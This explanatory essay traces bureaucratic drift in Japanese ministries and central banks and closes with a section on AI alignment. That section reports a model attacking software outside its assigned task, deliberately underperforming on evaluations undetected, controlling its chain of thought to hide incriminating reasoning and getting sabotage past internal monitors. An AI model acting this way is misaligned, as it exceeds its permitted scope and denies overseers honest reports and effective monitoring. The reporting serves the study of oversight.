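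Ministries also chose their own leaders. The law let ministers appoint senior officials, but Tanaka (2018), in *Should Civil Servants Offer Allegiance or Expertise?*, says they merely endorsed what each ministry's personnel department had decided. Recruits came from the best universities, above all Tokyo University's law faculty. Their pay was modest, but when they retired, usually in their early fifties, the ministry found them good jobs in companies and public corporations, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Shimada Logie, who was an official for 33 years, explains in *The Japanese Civil Service* that those who had done more for the ministry got more in the end. This gave officials, like US forest rangers, good reason to care what their colleagues thought of them.

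Shigeru Sahashi, who became MITI's top career official in 1964, was the model for the hero of a popular novel. "We are employed by the state, not by the Minister," the character says.

Bureaucratic drift is hard to find where ministries draft their own laws. In the pollution example, suppose the ruling party would have written 50 into the law if it had had its own experts, but it passes a ministry's bill that sets 65, which the ministry then enforces exactly. Policy matches what the enacting coalition agreed to, yet the ministry has got what it wanted. If Johnson is right, Japanese officials had most of their influence before a law passed, as Harvey Wiley did over American food law.

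Johnson's claim about growth is separate from his claim about who governed, because a ministry could overrule politicians and still do little for the economy, or help the economy on politicians' orders. Economists such as Hugh Patrick gave private companies most of the credit for growth, but that does not settle who governed. A bigger problem for Johnson's claim about who governed is that MITI lost one of its most important political fights. In 1963 it sought a law to promote and reorganise selected industries, which Sahashi had championed, but the Diet never passed the bill.

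### The case that the party ruled

*Japan's Political Marketplace* (Ramseyer and Rosenbluth, 1993) treated the LDP as the principal and the ministries as its agents. Since obedient and independent ministries would have looked much alike (the problem of observational equivalence), Ramseyer and Rosenbluth examined the party's means of control. *Who rules Japan?*, a blog post about their work, lists several. The party could veto whatever a ministry did and controlled promotions. It encouraged constituents to report complaints, a form of fire-alarm oversight, and aspiring politicians worked inside the ministries. Ambitious officials would then avoid displeasing the party, and its silence would mean that it was satisfied, much as Weingast and Moran had argued about Congress.

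The political scientist Michio Muramatsu had already argued that officials were active but worked on the LDP's behalf, anticipating its wishes. Shimada Logie likens Muramatsu's picture of politicians and officials to a rugby scrum, bound together by a shared aim. The LDP was less united. Groups of its members, known as tribes, each specialised in a field such as construction and pressed the ministry in charge to help the interests that funded them. A ministry with a loyal tribe could therefore resist an LDP prime minister. In the spatial model, an agency has almost no room to drift under a single disciplined party, but the LDP often behaved more like a coalition.

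Some of the same facts fit both accounts. Retirement jobs made officials loyal to their ministry if it alone handed out the jobs, but cautious towards the LDP if the party could block them. Many LDP members were former senior officials, who could tell when a ministry was misleading the party but may also have shared the ministry's aims.

In *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats* (2003), Ramseyer and Yoshiro Miwa went further, arguing that politicians seldom let officials change companies' decisions at all. They re-examined the most famous example of MITI's power, its 1965 dispute with Sumitomo Metals, which had refused to limit its steel output. They concluded that Sumitomo won, contrary to the usual account, in which the company gave way after MITI threatened its imports of coking coal. If they are right, MITI was weaker than Johnson thought, but its dispute with a steelmaker is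 weak evidence of whether it obeyed the LDP.

### Disputes over tax

Better evidence comes from cases where the party and a ministry clearly wanted different things. From the late 1970s, the Ministry of Finance wanted a broad consumption tax to reduce the government's deficits. Prime Minister Masayoshi Ohira dropped the idea during the 1979 election campaign, and another version failed in 1987. The Diet finally passed a 3 per cent tax in 1988.

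In *The Problem of Bureaucratic Rationality* (1994), the political scientist Junko Kato argued that the ministry succeeded by sharing its expertise with LDP politicians and winning over the party's leaders, rather than by keeping what it knew to itself. Curtis instead stresses that politicians refused the tax for at least ten years after the ministry first insisted on it. They also pushed through tax cuts that the ministry opposed.

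The party could evidently say no, which counts against Johnson. But the ministry spent a decade, through several governments, persuading the party to adopt a tax that contributed to its loss of the upper house in 1989. The ministry would hardly have done this if it had wanted only what the party wanted.

The LDP's loss of power in 1993 provided another test, since officials now answered to different parties. According to Wikisum's *Ramseyer and Rosenbluth*, David Arase argued in a 1994 review that events had contradicted the book, because officials successfully pushed the consumption tax on the new governing parties and resisted their reforms. He probably overstated the officials' success. Curtis recounts that the finance ministry's top official openly sided with Ichiro Ozawa, a coalition leader, in trying to raise the tax to 7 per cent under the name of a welfare tax. After an outcry the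 prime minister withdrew the plan within days, and the rate rose only to 5 per cent, in 1997.

Officials could still undermine their own minister. Masayoshi Takemura, finance minister from 1994 to 1996, told Curtis that his officials kept calling his plans technically infeasible. When he insisted, they replied that they had just spoken to a former prime minister, the LDP's policy chief and a leading Socialist, who all sided with them. A few days later, a television commentator told Curtis that finance officials had brought him clippings and data critical of Takemura, who was about to appear on his programme. The commentator's account makes Takemura's more believable. But the officials recruited other politicians against Takemura, so they were exploiting divisions among politicians rather than defying all of them.

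The balance had probably also changed over the years. Koh's *Japan's Administrative Elite* describes research from the 1980s that found politicians becoming more powerful. This research included Muramatsu's surveys and a study by Yung Park based on interviews with nearly 200 politicians, officials and others. Johnson's history stops in 1975, so he and his critics were partly describing different periods.

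### How the ministries lost their advantages

The ministries' reputation suffered first. The economic boom ended in 1991, major banks later collapsed, and corrupt finance officials turned out to have neglected to inspect them properly. The health ministry had failed to stop imports of blood products that infected many haemophiliacs with HIV, and its top official was involved in a kickback scandal over nursing homes. Shimada Logie writes that the public had seen politicians as more or less corrupt, but officials as arrogant, competent and clean. In Carpenter's account, American agencies' autonomy depended on that kind of reputation. Once Japan's ministries lost theirs, politicians who attacked them had voters on their side.

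Electoral reform in 1994 weakened the policy tribes allied with the ministries. Under the old system, several LDP candidates competed in the same district, so a candidate could stand out by serving a particular industry. From 1996, most members of the lower house came from single-seat districts, where the party nominated one candidate and its leader could refuse to nominate a rebel. The tribes lost influence only gradually, however. In 2002, Curtis still thought the new districts suited politicians who concentrated on winning local projects.

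Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto began reorganising the government in 1996, and the changes took effect in 2001. *Japan's Problematic Administrative Reform* explains that the reform merged ministries and gave the cabinet more capacity to make policy. MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. With a stronger Cabinet Office, the prime minister could start a policy without waiting for a ministry's draft, so the ministries lost much of their control over what reached the cabinet. The reform also put more politicians into each ministry, but Curtis expected little from them because they had no staff of their own. He thought officials would simply have more politicians to "educate".

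Junichiro Koizumi, prime minister from 2001 to 2006, took several years to show how far a leader could go under the new rules. In early 2002 LDP leaders were still blocking his plans by using the custom that the party approved bills before the cabinet submitted them. In 2005 LDP rebels helped defeat his bills to privatise the postal service. He called an election, denied the rebels the party's nomination, ran candidates against them and won easily. After that, ministries could no longer rely on a tribe to protect them from a popular prime minister.

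In 2007, Shinzo Abe's first government passed a law that banned ministries from finding jobs for their retiring officials, a practice that had been an important reward for loyalty. But in 2017 investigators found that the education ministry was still arranging such jobs.

The Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ) took office in 2009 promising that politicians would lead. It abolished the regular meeting at which the ministries' top officials had settled business before the cabinet met, and ministers and their political deputies took over decisions that officials used to make. Officials no longer coordinated policy, but the politicians still needed their knowledge. SGI (2014), part of a project that compares how well governments perform, reports that the early DPJ cabinets met resistance in their own party and alienated officials, and that later ones backed down. By 2011 the top officials were meeting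 regularly again. In 2012 the DPJ passed a law raising the consumption tax to 10 per cent, as the finance ministry had long wanted, although the party's leader had promised in 2009 not to raise the tax for four years.

The LDP returned to power in December 2012, again under Abe, and in 2014 the Diet ended the ministries' control of their own senior promotions. The new Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs covers about 600 posts. In Tanaka's account, the chief cabinet secretary (the prime minister's closest deputy) screens candidates on whether they are suited to carry out the cabinet's policies, and those who pass go on a list. Each ministry proposes appointments from the list, and its minister, the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary must all approve them. The prime minister and chief cabinet secretary can also suggest appointments and dismissals. An advisory council on which Tanaka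 served had recommended a shortlist of two or three qualified candidates for each post, but politicians can choose from a list of hundreds.

These changes are hard to reconcile with the strong form of either theory. Politicians took away the ministries' advantages mostly by passing ordinary laws, so officials had held those advantages only as long as politicians allowed it. But if the LDP had already controlled promotions as firmly as Ramseyer and Rosenbluth argued, Abe would hardly have needed a new law to take charge of them. Perhaps the tribes had influenced promotions before, and the law transferred that influence to the prime minister.

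### Guessing what the prime minister wants

In 2016 the finance ministry sold state land to a private school operator, Moritomo Gakuen, for a small fraction of the original estimate. The school's president had boasted of support from Akie Abe, the prime minister's wife. When the press reported the sale in 2017, the finance official responsible told the Diet that there had been no political influence. Ministry staff then secretly rewrote the records to match his answer, removing the names of Akie Abe and several politicians. A local official whom the ministry had forced to take part later killed himself.

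Abe denied any involvement, and no order from him has come to light. Many Japanese critics think officials acted on what they supposed he wanted. Ramseyer and Rosenbluth had described much the same habit as a way for a party to control officials without giving orders. But it is hard to hold a leader responsible for an instruction he never gave, a disadvantage their account leaves out. Officials may also guess wrong, or do things the leader would have forbidden if asked.

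The Kake case, also from 2017, is harder to judge. The education ministry had refused new university veterinary faculties for 52 years, then allowed one at a school owned by a friend of Abe's. Ministry records described the approval as the prime minister's will, which the government denied. Kihei Maekawa, a former head of the ministry, said that "you can't go against the wishes or preferences of the prime minister's office". He knew the ministry well, but he had resigned over its illegal job placements and so had reason to resent the government. Abe may have been overcoming a ministry that protected existing vets, but because his friend benefited, it is difficult to tell political control from favouritism.

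Shimada Logie adds an example from the labour ministry. In 2018 the ministry changed how it processed wage statistics, after one of the prime minister's secretaries had expressed dissatisfaction with the figures. The change raised reported wage growth, but the ministry denied that it had meant to please him.

It is uncertain how much of this the 2014 reform caused. Tanaka thinks it made an old problem worse, because Japanese officials had never been independent of politicians or of their own ministry's interests. Ministries hid embarrassing records before the Bureau existed. In 1996, for example, a new health minister found files on the contaminated blood products that his officials had claimed they couldn't find. In the Moritomo case, the finance ministry had its own reputation to protect as well as Abe's. Still, senior officials now had much more to lose by displeasing the prime minister.

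Tanaka recommends open competition and independent selection committees, with politicians choosing only from a short list, as in Britain and Australia. This would give politicians less power to reward officials who tell them what they want to hear, without giving appointments back to the ministries.

### Recruitment and the position in 2026

Shimada Logie reports that applications to the civil service had fallen since 2011 and that more young officials were resigning. In 2018 only 20 per cent of recruits at the highest level came from Tokyo University, which had once supplied most of them. She connects these trends to Gailmard and Patty's argument that officials have less reason to become experts when they can't influence policy. A 2017 survey by the National Personnel Authority, which oversees conditions in the civil service, found that officials in their thirties wanted fairer workloads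 and clearer responsibilities more than a greater say in decisions. She sums up their attitude as "We make policy as ordered by politics. Its result is none of our business."

But the fall in applications began three years before the Bureau opened, so the Bureau can't have started it. Japan also has fewer young people each year, and ministry officials work notoriously long hours. One official in the office handling Covid-19 reportedly worked 378 hours of overtime in a month, against a government guideline of 80. Those hours may be related to political control, since Shimada Logie complains that ministers rarely set priorities, but long hours would put off applicants whoever controlled promotions.

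Kobayashi's *Giving Govt Workers Sense of Growth Would Benefit Japan* (2026) reports that applications for career-track posts rose in spring 2026, the first increase in four years. About one in five young career officials still leaves within ten years, though that share has fallen. Better pay may have helped. Jiji Press' *Japan to Raise Salaries, Bonuses for Govt Workers* (2026) reports that the personnel authority recommended an average rise of 3.51 per cent in monthly salaries, the fifth yearly increase in a row. If applications keep rising while the prime minister still controls senior appointments, that control was probably not the main reason for the earlier decline, but one year's increase is not enough to tell.

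Some writers still hold a version of Johnson's view. Murphy, in *Privilege Preserved*, claims that officials have more or less run Japan since the seventeenth century, with one break after 1868. That is hard to accept for the years since 2014. SGI's *Executive Capacity* notes that the Cabinet Office became much stronger under Abe, but that leading politicians, not officials, held the power there. An article from the Tokyo Foundation warns that interest groups that once worked through individual ministries may now be turning to the prime minister's office, and that officials' loyalties may be shifting there too.

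Recent governments have continued to centralise. In July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government set up a National Intelligence Council and a National Intelligence Bureau, according to Jiji Press' *Students Rush to Govt Intelligence Job Experience Event*. The courts and the Diet have also sometimes checked the executive. In January 2025 the Osaka High Court overturned the finance ministry's refusal to say whether it held certain Moritomo documents, and that April the ministry began releasing them to the widow of the official who had died. In March 2025, when the government had no majority in the lower house, both chambers amended the budget, which the Diet had almost never done in Johnson's day.

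## Have central banks outgrown the mandates they were given?

While Japan's politicians were taking power from the ministries, they gave some of it to the central bank. A 1997 law ended the government's power to give the Bank of Japan orders or dismiss its governor over policy. New Zealand, Britain and the countries preparing to adopt the euro made similar changes around the same time. Their legislatures wanted someone other than politicians to control inflation. But since 2008, central banks have also rescued companies, bought trillions in government debt and taken up climate policy, sometimes without new instructions from a legislature.

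### Why choose a banker who disagrees with you?

Central banks are the best-known exception to the ally principle, and economists have a standard model to explain why.

In the model, inflation raises output only when it is unexpected. If prices rise faster than firms and workers expected when they agreed wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point. The government wants zero inflation and output 4 points above normal. Its loss is the square of inflation plus half the square of the gap between actual output and that target.

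If people expect no inflation and the government delivers none, output stays at its normal level and the government's loss is 0.5 × 16, or 8. But the government can cut its loss to about 5.3 by creating inflation of 1.3 per cent. People can work this out, so they will expect 1.3 per cent, and the government will then want about 1.8 per cent. The process stops at 2 per cent, where the harm to the government from slightly more inflation would equal the gain. Everyone now expects 2 per cent, so output is still at its normal level. The government's loss is then 12, higher than if it could have made people believe a promise of zero inflation.

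In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a "conservative" central banker, who cares less about output than the government does. In this model, inflation equals the weight the policymaker puts on output multiplied by the extra output the policymaker wants. It is 2 per cent (0.5 × 4) if the government decides and 0.4 per cent if a banker with a weight of 0.1 does. Output is normal in both cases, so the loss falls from 12 to about 8.2, even when measured with the government's own weight of 0.5.

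But this banker does less to protect output in a crisis. If an oil shock took 3 points off output after people had agreed wages, the government would let inflation rise by 1 point, which would limit the fall in output to 2 points. The banker would let inflation rise by less than 0.3 points, and output would fall by 2.7. If shocks usually move output by 3 points up or down, the government still does better with the banker, because its average loss is 12 rather than 15. If they usually move it by 9 points, the government does better to keep control, because its average loss is 39 rather than 42. Susanne Lohmann argued in 1992 that the government should therefore keep a power to overrule the bank in extreme conditions, at some penalty to itself. Britain's law includes a power of this kind.

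A central banker who delivers 0.4 per cent inflation has not drifted, because the legislature chose him for aims that differ from its own. He would drift if he used his independence for some other purpose.

The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, because a government that can't keep a promise of low inflation may also break a promise to leave the central banker alone. Whether it does depends on how hard the law makes it to dismiss the banker. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), doubted the model because the central bankers he knew did not try to push output above normal. He therefore saw no need to appoint unusually conservative ones.

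### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment. Output was no less stable in countries with independent banks, contrary to what Rogoff's model predicts.

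A comparison of 16 countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on stable prices under any law. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a strong financial industry opposes inflation and also lobbies for an independent central bank, which would produce the same pattern. Legal independence also seemed to matter little in developing countries. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that inflation there was related to how often governments replaced the central bank's governor, but high inflation may also lead governments to dismiss governors.

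In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reviewed 59 studies of central bank independence and inflation. They found signs that studies showing an effect were more likely to be published, but independence still lowered inflation after they corrected for this. Thomas Drechsel used records of presidents' contacts with Fed officials to study political pressure. He found that pressure like President Nixon's on the Fed's chairman before the 1972 election raised prices for years and did little to raise output.

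Independence does not guarantee low inflation, however. In 2022 inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent in the United States, 10.6 per cent in the euro area and 11.1 per cent in Britain, all of which had independent central banks. It passed 85 per cent that year in Turkey, where the president had dismissed three governors in two years and pressed for lower interest rates. On the whole, the evidence supports protecting interest-rate decisions from politicians, though it is uncertain how much this lowers inflation. That evidence does not cover the tasks central banks have taken on since 2008.

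### Where the new tasks came from

In 2008 the Fed lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and then $85 billion to the insurer AIG. It relied on a law from the 1930s that let it lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances", a power it had not used for about seventy years. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, said the Fed had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied power". In 2015 a trial judge found that the Fed had exceeded its legal authority by taking most of AIG's shares in return for the loan, but an appeals court threw out the ruling because the shareholder who brought the case had no right to sue.

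Congress responded in 2010 by banning rescues of single companies and requiring the Treasury secretary to approve emergency lending programmes. During the pandemic in 2020, it gave the Treasury up to $454 billion to support Fed lending to businesses, states and cities. That December it ended those programmes and barred the Fed from restarting them in the same form. Emergency lending is therefore a rare case of Congress narrowing an agency's power after seeing how the agency used it.

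Long before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve traded government debt to steer short-term interest rates. It could also lend heavily to markets and then stop. Richter (2026), in *The Fed's Balance Sheet under Burns, Miller, Volcker, Greenspan*, recounts that its balance sheet rose by almost 20 per cent in the days after the attacks of September 2001 and soon returned to its earlier size. From late 2008 the Fed bought long-term bonds to lower long-term interest rates, and kept them. Its assets rose from about $900 billion before the crisis to almost $9 trillion in 2022. The Fed had long had clear power to buy government bonds, and the law lists "moderate long-term interest rates" among its goals. But Congress had probably not imagined purchases on this scale.

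The European Central Bank (ECB) had less discretion under its treaty, which makes price stability its main objective and forbids it to buy debt directly from governments. In 2010 it began buying the bonds of struggling countries from investors. In 2012 it offered to buy unlimited amounts from countries that accepted conditions. It never had to buy any, because the offer alone lowered borrowing costs. From 2015 it bought the debt of nearly all the euro countries to raise inflation, which was too low.

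The European Union's highest court approved the 2015 programme, but Germany's Constitutional Court disagreed by seven votes to one in May 2020. The German judges held that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the purchases' benefits against their economic side effects, such as those on savers and house prices. They did not find that it had illegally financed governments. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB supplied the missing reasoning. The ECB let German officials see its internal papers, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued.

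Politicians can hardly correct the ECB, because changing the treaty requires every member state's consent. In the spatial model, the bank can choose any policy between those preferred by the two governments that disagree most without being overruled.

Central banks came to be involved in climate policy in different ways. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned in 2015 that climate change threatened financial stability. In 2017 the Bank helped found an international climate network for central banks. In March 2021 the British government added the move to a net-zero economy to the economic policies it asked the Bank to support. Later that year the Bank began to favour companies with better climate records when it bought corporate bonds.

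The ECB began doing the same in 2022. It cited the risk to prices and its treaty duty to support the EU's general economic policies, which by then included a legal target of climate neutrality by 2050. The Fed joined the climate network in late 2020 and left in January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. Congress had not changed the Fed's duties in between, so the Fed's climate work looks like an aim it had adopted, and could drop, on its own.

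| Task | Central bank | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising the euro area's largest banks, from 2014 | ECB | EU governments added it |
| Lending to businesses and cities, 2020 | Fed | Congress funded it |
| Favouring greener companies' bonds, 2021 | Bank of England | Government added the aim, Bank chose the method |
| Rescue loans, 2008 | Fed | Broad power used in a new way |
| Large-scale purchases of government debt | Fed, ECB | Broad power used in a new way |
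| Favouring greener companies' bonds, 2022 | ECB | Broad power used in a new way |
| Joining the climate network | Fed, Bank of England | Bank's own aim |
| "Inclusive" employment goal, 2020 | Fed | Bank's own reading of its mandate |

The last row concerns maximum employment, a goal that Congress gave the Fed but never defined. The Fed had to give it some meaning, and in August 2020 it redefined maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal". Many people took the new wording as a sign that the Fed would accept more inflation to help groups with high unemployment. If so, the Fed changed the balance between employment and stable prices, which Congress had left as equal goals.

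### Two insiders' criticism

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out tests for delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). He thinks a legislature should insulate an agency only when the legislature can state a clear goal that the public broadly supports over time, politicians would be tempted to depart from that goal, and the agency would not have to make large choices about who gains and loses. Setting interest rates to control inflation passes these tests reasonably well, but choosing which companies or regions get credit does not. Tucker accepts that central banks must act in a crisis, but he wants legislatures to decide beforehand how far they may go.

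Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, makes a harsher case in *Commanding Heights* (Warsh, 2025), a lecture he gave a year before he became the Fed's chairman, and uses the phrase "institutional drift". He still supports the bond purchases of 2008 but thinks the Fed should have stopped buying when the crisis ended. In November 2010 he voted to buy another $600 billion even though he disagreed with the decision, and he resigned soon afterwards. He argues that the Fed made it easier for Congress to spend by holding down the government's borrowing costs. He also says that climate change and inclusion are matters for elected politicians, and that the Fed weakens the case for its independence each time it takes up either one.

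His argument about inflation is weak. He links the Fed's wider ambitions to its failure to control prices, but inflation surged at the same time in countries whose central banks had other priorities. Cheap borrowing may well have encouraged deficits, but Congress evidently didn't need the Fed's help to overspend. US deficits stayed near 6 per cent of national income from 2023 to 2025, while the Fed was shrinking its holdings and interest rates were high.

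Defenders of the central banks reply that nobody else could act in time. In September 2008, the Fed lent to AIG within days of the company losing access to credit. Two weeks later the House rejected the government's plan to support the banks, and Congress took several more days to pass one. In Europe, a joint rescue fund needed the approval of national parliaments while Italy's and Spain's borrowing costs were rising by the week.

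This is a good defence of what the banks did in 2008 and 2012, but it doesn't explain why the Fed still holds trillions in bonds. The case for the 2010 purchases is less clear. Financial markets had calmed by then, which supports Warsh, but unemployment was still above 9 per cent and inflation was low. Congress had told the Fed to care about employment, and was itself too divided to do much about unemployment through spending. By that standard the Fed was doing its job with an unusual tool. The defence doesn't cover joining a climate network, which wasn't a response to an emergency.

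### What Warsh has changed

Warsh took over as chairman in May 2026 and has so far mainly changed how the Fed communicates. After his first rate-setting meeting, on 17 June, the Fed issued a statement less than half the usual length, according to Business Standard's *Kevin Warsh puts stamp on Fed with immediate changes to usual routine*. The statement dropped forward guidance, the practice of hinting at future interest rates. Warsh also declined to add his own forecast to the officials' published projections. ECO's *A nova Fed de Warsh* (2026) reports that in October he announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027, and two in 2028, would be devoted to long-term strategy, with no vote on rates.

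These changes do little to narrow the Fed's role, and they may make it harder to monitor. The Associated Press's *Warsh's gamble* (2026) reports that the Fed began publishing its minutes and transcripts in the 1990s under pressure from Congress. Warsh reasonably argues that officials who publish a forecast become reluctant to abandon it. But legislators will have less information to judge whether the Fed is keeping to its mandate.

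He has moved more slowly on the bonds. In June he set up five task forces, one of them to review what was then a $6.7 trillion balance sheet. At the same meeting the Fed reaffirmed its policy of keeping ample reserves in the banking system, which requires large holdings. It was even buying more short-term government debt, as Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reports. Many of his colleagues think the present system controls interest rates well. By late November the task force had not reported, and most of the $2.2 trillion reduction in the balance sheet since 2022 had happened before he arrived.

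A chairman can't do much about this alone. Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wants the Fed to Stop Explaining Everything* points out that Warsh needs the votes of a committee whose members built many of the practices he dislikes. He also kept all of the senior staff directors. The committee limits what a president can get by choosing the chairman, too. Trump has long demanded lower interest rates, but in September the Fed raised them under Warsh, whom he had picked.

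### Trump v. Cook

Trump had also tried to change the committee's membership. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed. Five days after the accusation became public, Trump announced that he was dismissing her, which no president had tried to do to a governor before. She denied wrongdoing and sued.

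Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the law lets the president remove them only "for cause" but doesn't define the phrase. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided five to four on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court let Governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the government's claim that courts can't review a president's reasons for removal. He wrote that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. It can't be an excuse for finding a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise, he wrote, governors would vote knowing that any past misstep could get them removed.

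The decision rests on the much narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook notice of the evidence, a way to respond or a deadline for doing so. His main warning was a social media post, "Cook must resign, now!!!" The majority did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were true, or whether they would amount to cause if true. A written exchange might satisfy the requirement for a hearing.

The White House is now trying to meet that requirement. In October it set up a committee of inquiry consisting of Trump's top economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook has refused to appear before it, and her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide what counts as cause, and the ruling's value depends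 largely on their answer. If an unproven allegation about a private mortgage is enough, a president could probably find a similar allegation against most governors.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Roberts had held that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. He distinguished the Fed mainly by its history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Both did some of a central bank's work, and private shareholders chose all or most of their directors. He concluded that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and that the Fed continues that tradition. He also pointed to the Fed's structure. The Fed sets its own budget, and officials from privately owned regional banks vote on interest rates alongside the governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause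 Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception, for now, to the general rule in *Slaughter*.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the question needed more than a few paragraphs. Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the governors' protection. He argued that the early banks regulated nobody, whereas the Fed's board can fine banks $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. Mises Wire, a site hostile to central banking, quotes that example with approval.

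Thomas's objection is strongest against bank supervision, the work that has grown most since 2008. The history Roberts relies on supports protecting decisions about monetary policy, but supervising banks looks much more like the Federal Trade Commission's work. Warsh said in his lecture that the Fed deserves no special deference in supervision. But the same governors do both jobs, so *Cook* protects them in both. Congress could give supervision to an agency that answers to the president and leave monetary policy insulated.

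Warsh also said in 2025 that the Fed's independence is "chiefly up to the Fed", but Cook's case suggests otherwise. The Fed had left the climate network seven months before Trump tried to dismiss her, and he wanted lower interest rates, which even a central bank that kept strictly to its mandate would have had to refuse.

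## What does the record of agencies suggest about AI systems drifting from their designers' intent?

Central bankers usually know more about money than the legislators who oversee them, and developers of artificial intelligence may come to oversee systems that know more than they do. AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals people meant it to have, so a misaligned system resembles an agency that drifts. Several writers have asked whether the controls on agencies would work on AI.

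Economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives that will make the agent serve the principal anyway. Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom?* that an AI developer has the more basic task of giving the agent the right goals to begin with. The developer can misjudge what she wants or convey it badly, or the system can turn the goal into the wrong actions. Korinek and Balwit don't think the difference is absolute, because managers and military leaders also try to change what people want, as the Forest Service did with its rangers.

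LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sees a larger difference. He argues that people bring their own values to a job, while an AI system has only the objectives its makers program. This offers limited reassurance, since he also thinks nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. A system may also do exactly what its developer wants and still fail the other people it affects, so it matters whose intent counts, as it does with agencies.

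### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo (2025) makes the most direct use of the record in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* He asks when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI, such as deciding when a company must fully evaluate a new model's risks. He thinks the legal rules that restrain agencies offer useful lessons because agencies pose a similar problem for their overseers.

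One lesson is to delegate to AI systems only for limited purposes, as the intelligible principle and major questions doctrines require of Congress. People could give a system clear guidance, leave the final decision to an accountable human, and keep some subjects largely for themselves, such as the military use of autonomous AI. But the intelligible principle is a weaker model than Caputo suggests, because the Supreme Court has hardly ever enforced it. His own examples also show that the line is hard to draw, since he would keep decisions about "critical risk thresholds" under close human control but thinks AI could do much of the work of setting thresholds for evaluations.

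Some direct evidence suggests that clear limits help. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes simulated cybersecurity tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an attack on software outside its task, often after recognising the limits in its written reasoning. It did this much less often when researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. A list of permitted actions also rules out harmful actions that the overseer hasn't thought of. But it makes the agent somewhat less useful because, as Korinek and Balwit point out, an agent needs freedom to apply what it knows.

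Caputo also wants rule-making AI systems to take public comments and respond to them, as agencies do. He expects this to improve decisions and make them more legitimate. But Balla's findings on Medicare fees suggest caution. An AI system could read every comment, but people with a lot to lose would probably still write more of them.

Caputo's last lesson is that AI systems, like agencies, should have to give reasons and follow set procedures. A court that can't judge the science of a pollution rule can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision. The agency must also give its true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards. This is probably his most useful suggestion, because the overseer doesn't need to be as expert as the agent, but it works only if the AI system's stated reasons match its real ones.

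The law Caputo draws on has changed since he wrote. He took account of *Loper Bright* and warned that more change was under way, but he described agencies' independence by citing *Humphrey's Executor*, which *Trump v. Slaughter* has since overruled. His suggestions can still work as design ideas, since an AI company could adopt them whatever American courts decide. But the doctrine is harder to present as a tested balance between expertise and control now that the Supreme Court has rejected two of its main parts within two years.

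### Can people inspect an AI system's reasoning?

Caputo hoped that overseers might do better with AI than with agencies. Nobody can read an official's thoughts, but many AI models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work towards an answer. He suggested that monitoring this text and researching models' internal workings could provide "a more complete guarantee of legitimacy" than human agencies do.

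This was a reasonable hope at the time. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. But in a July 2025 position paper that Caputo cites, about forty researchers had already called the opportunity to monitor models this way new and fragile (TNW, 2026).

Astra is a setback for this hope. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of moderate length,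 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. A later OpenAI study, described in the Russian business magazine Инк, found that in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

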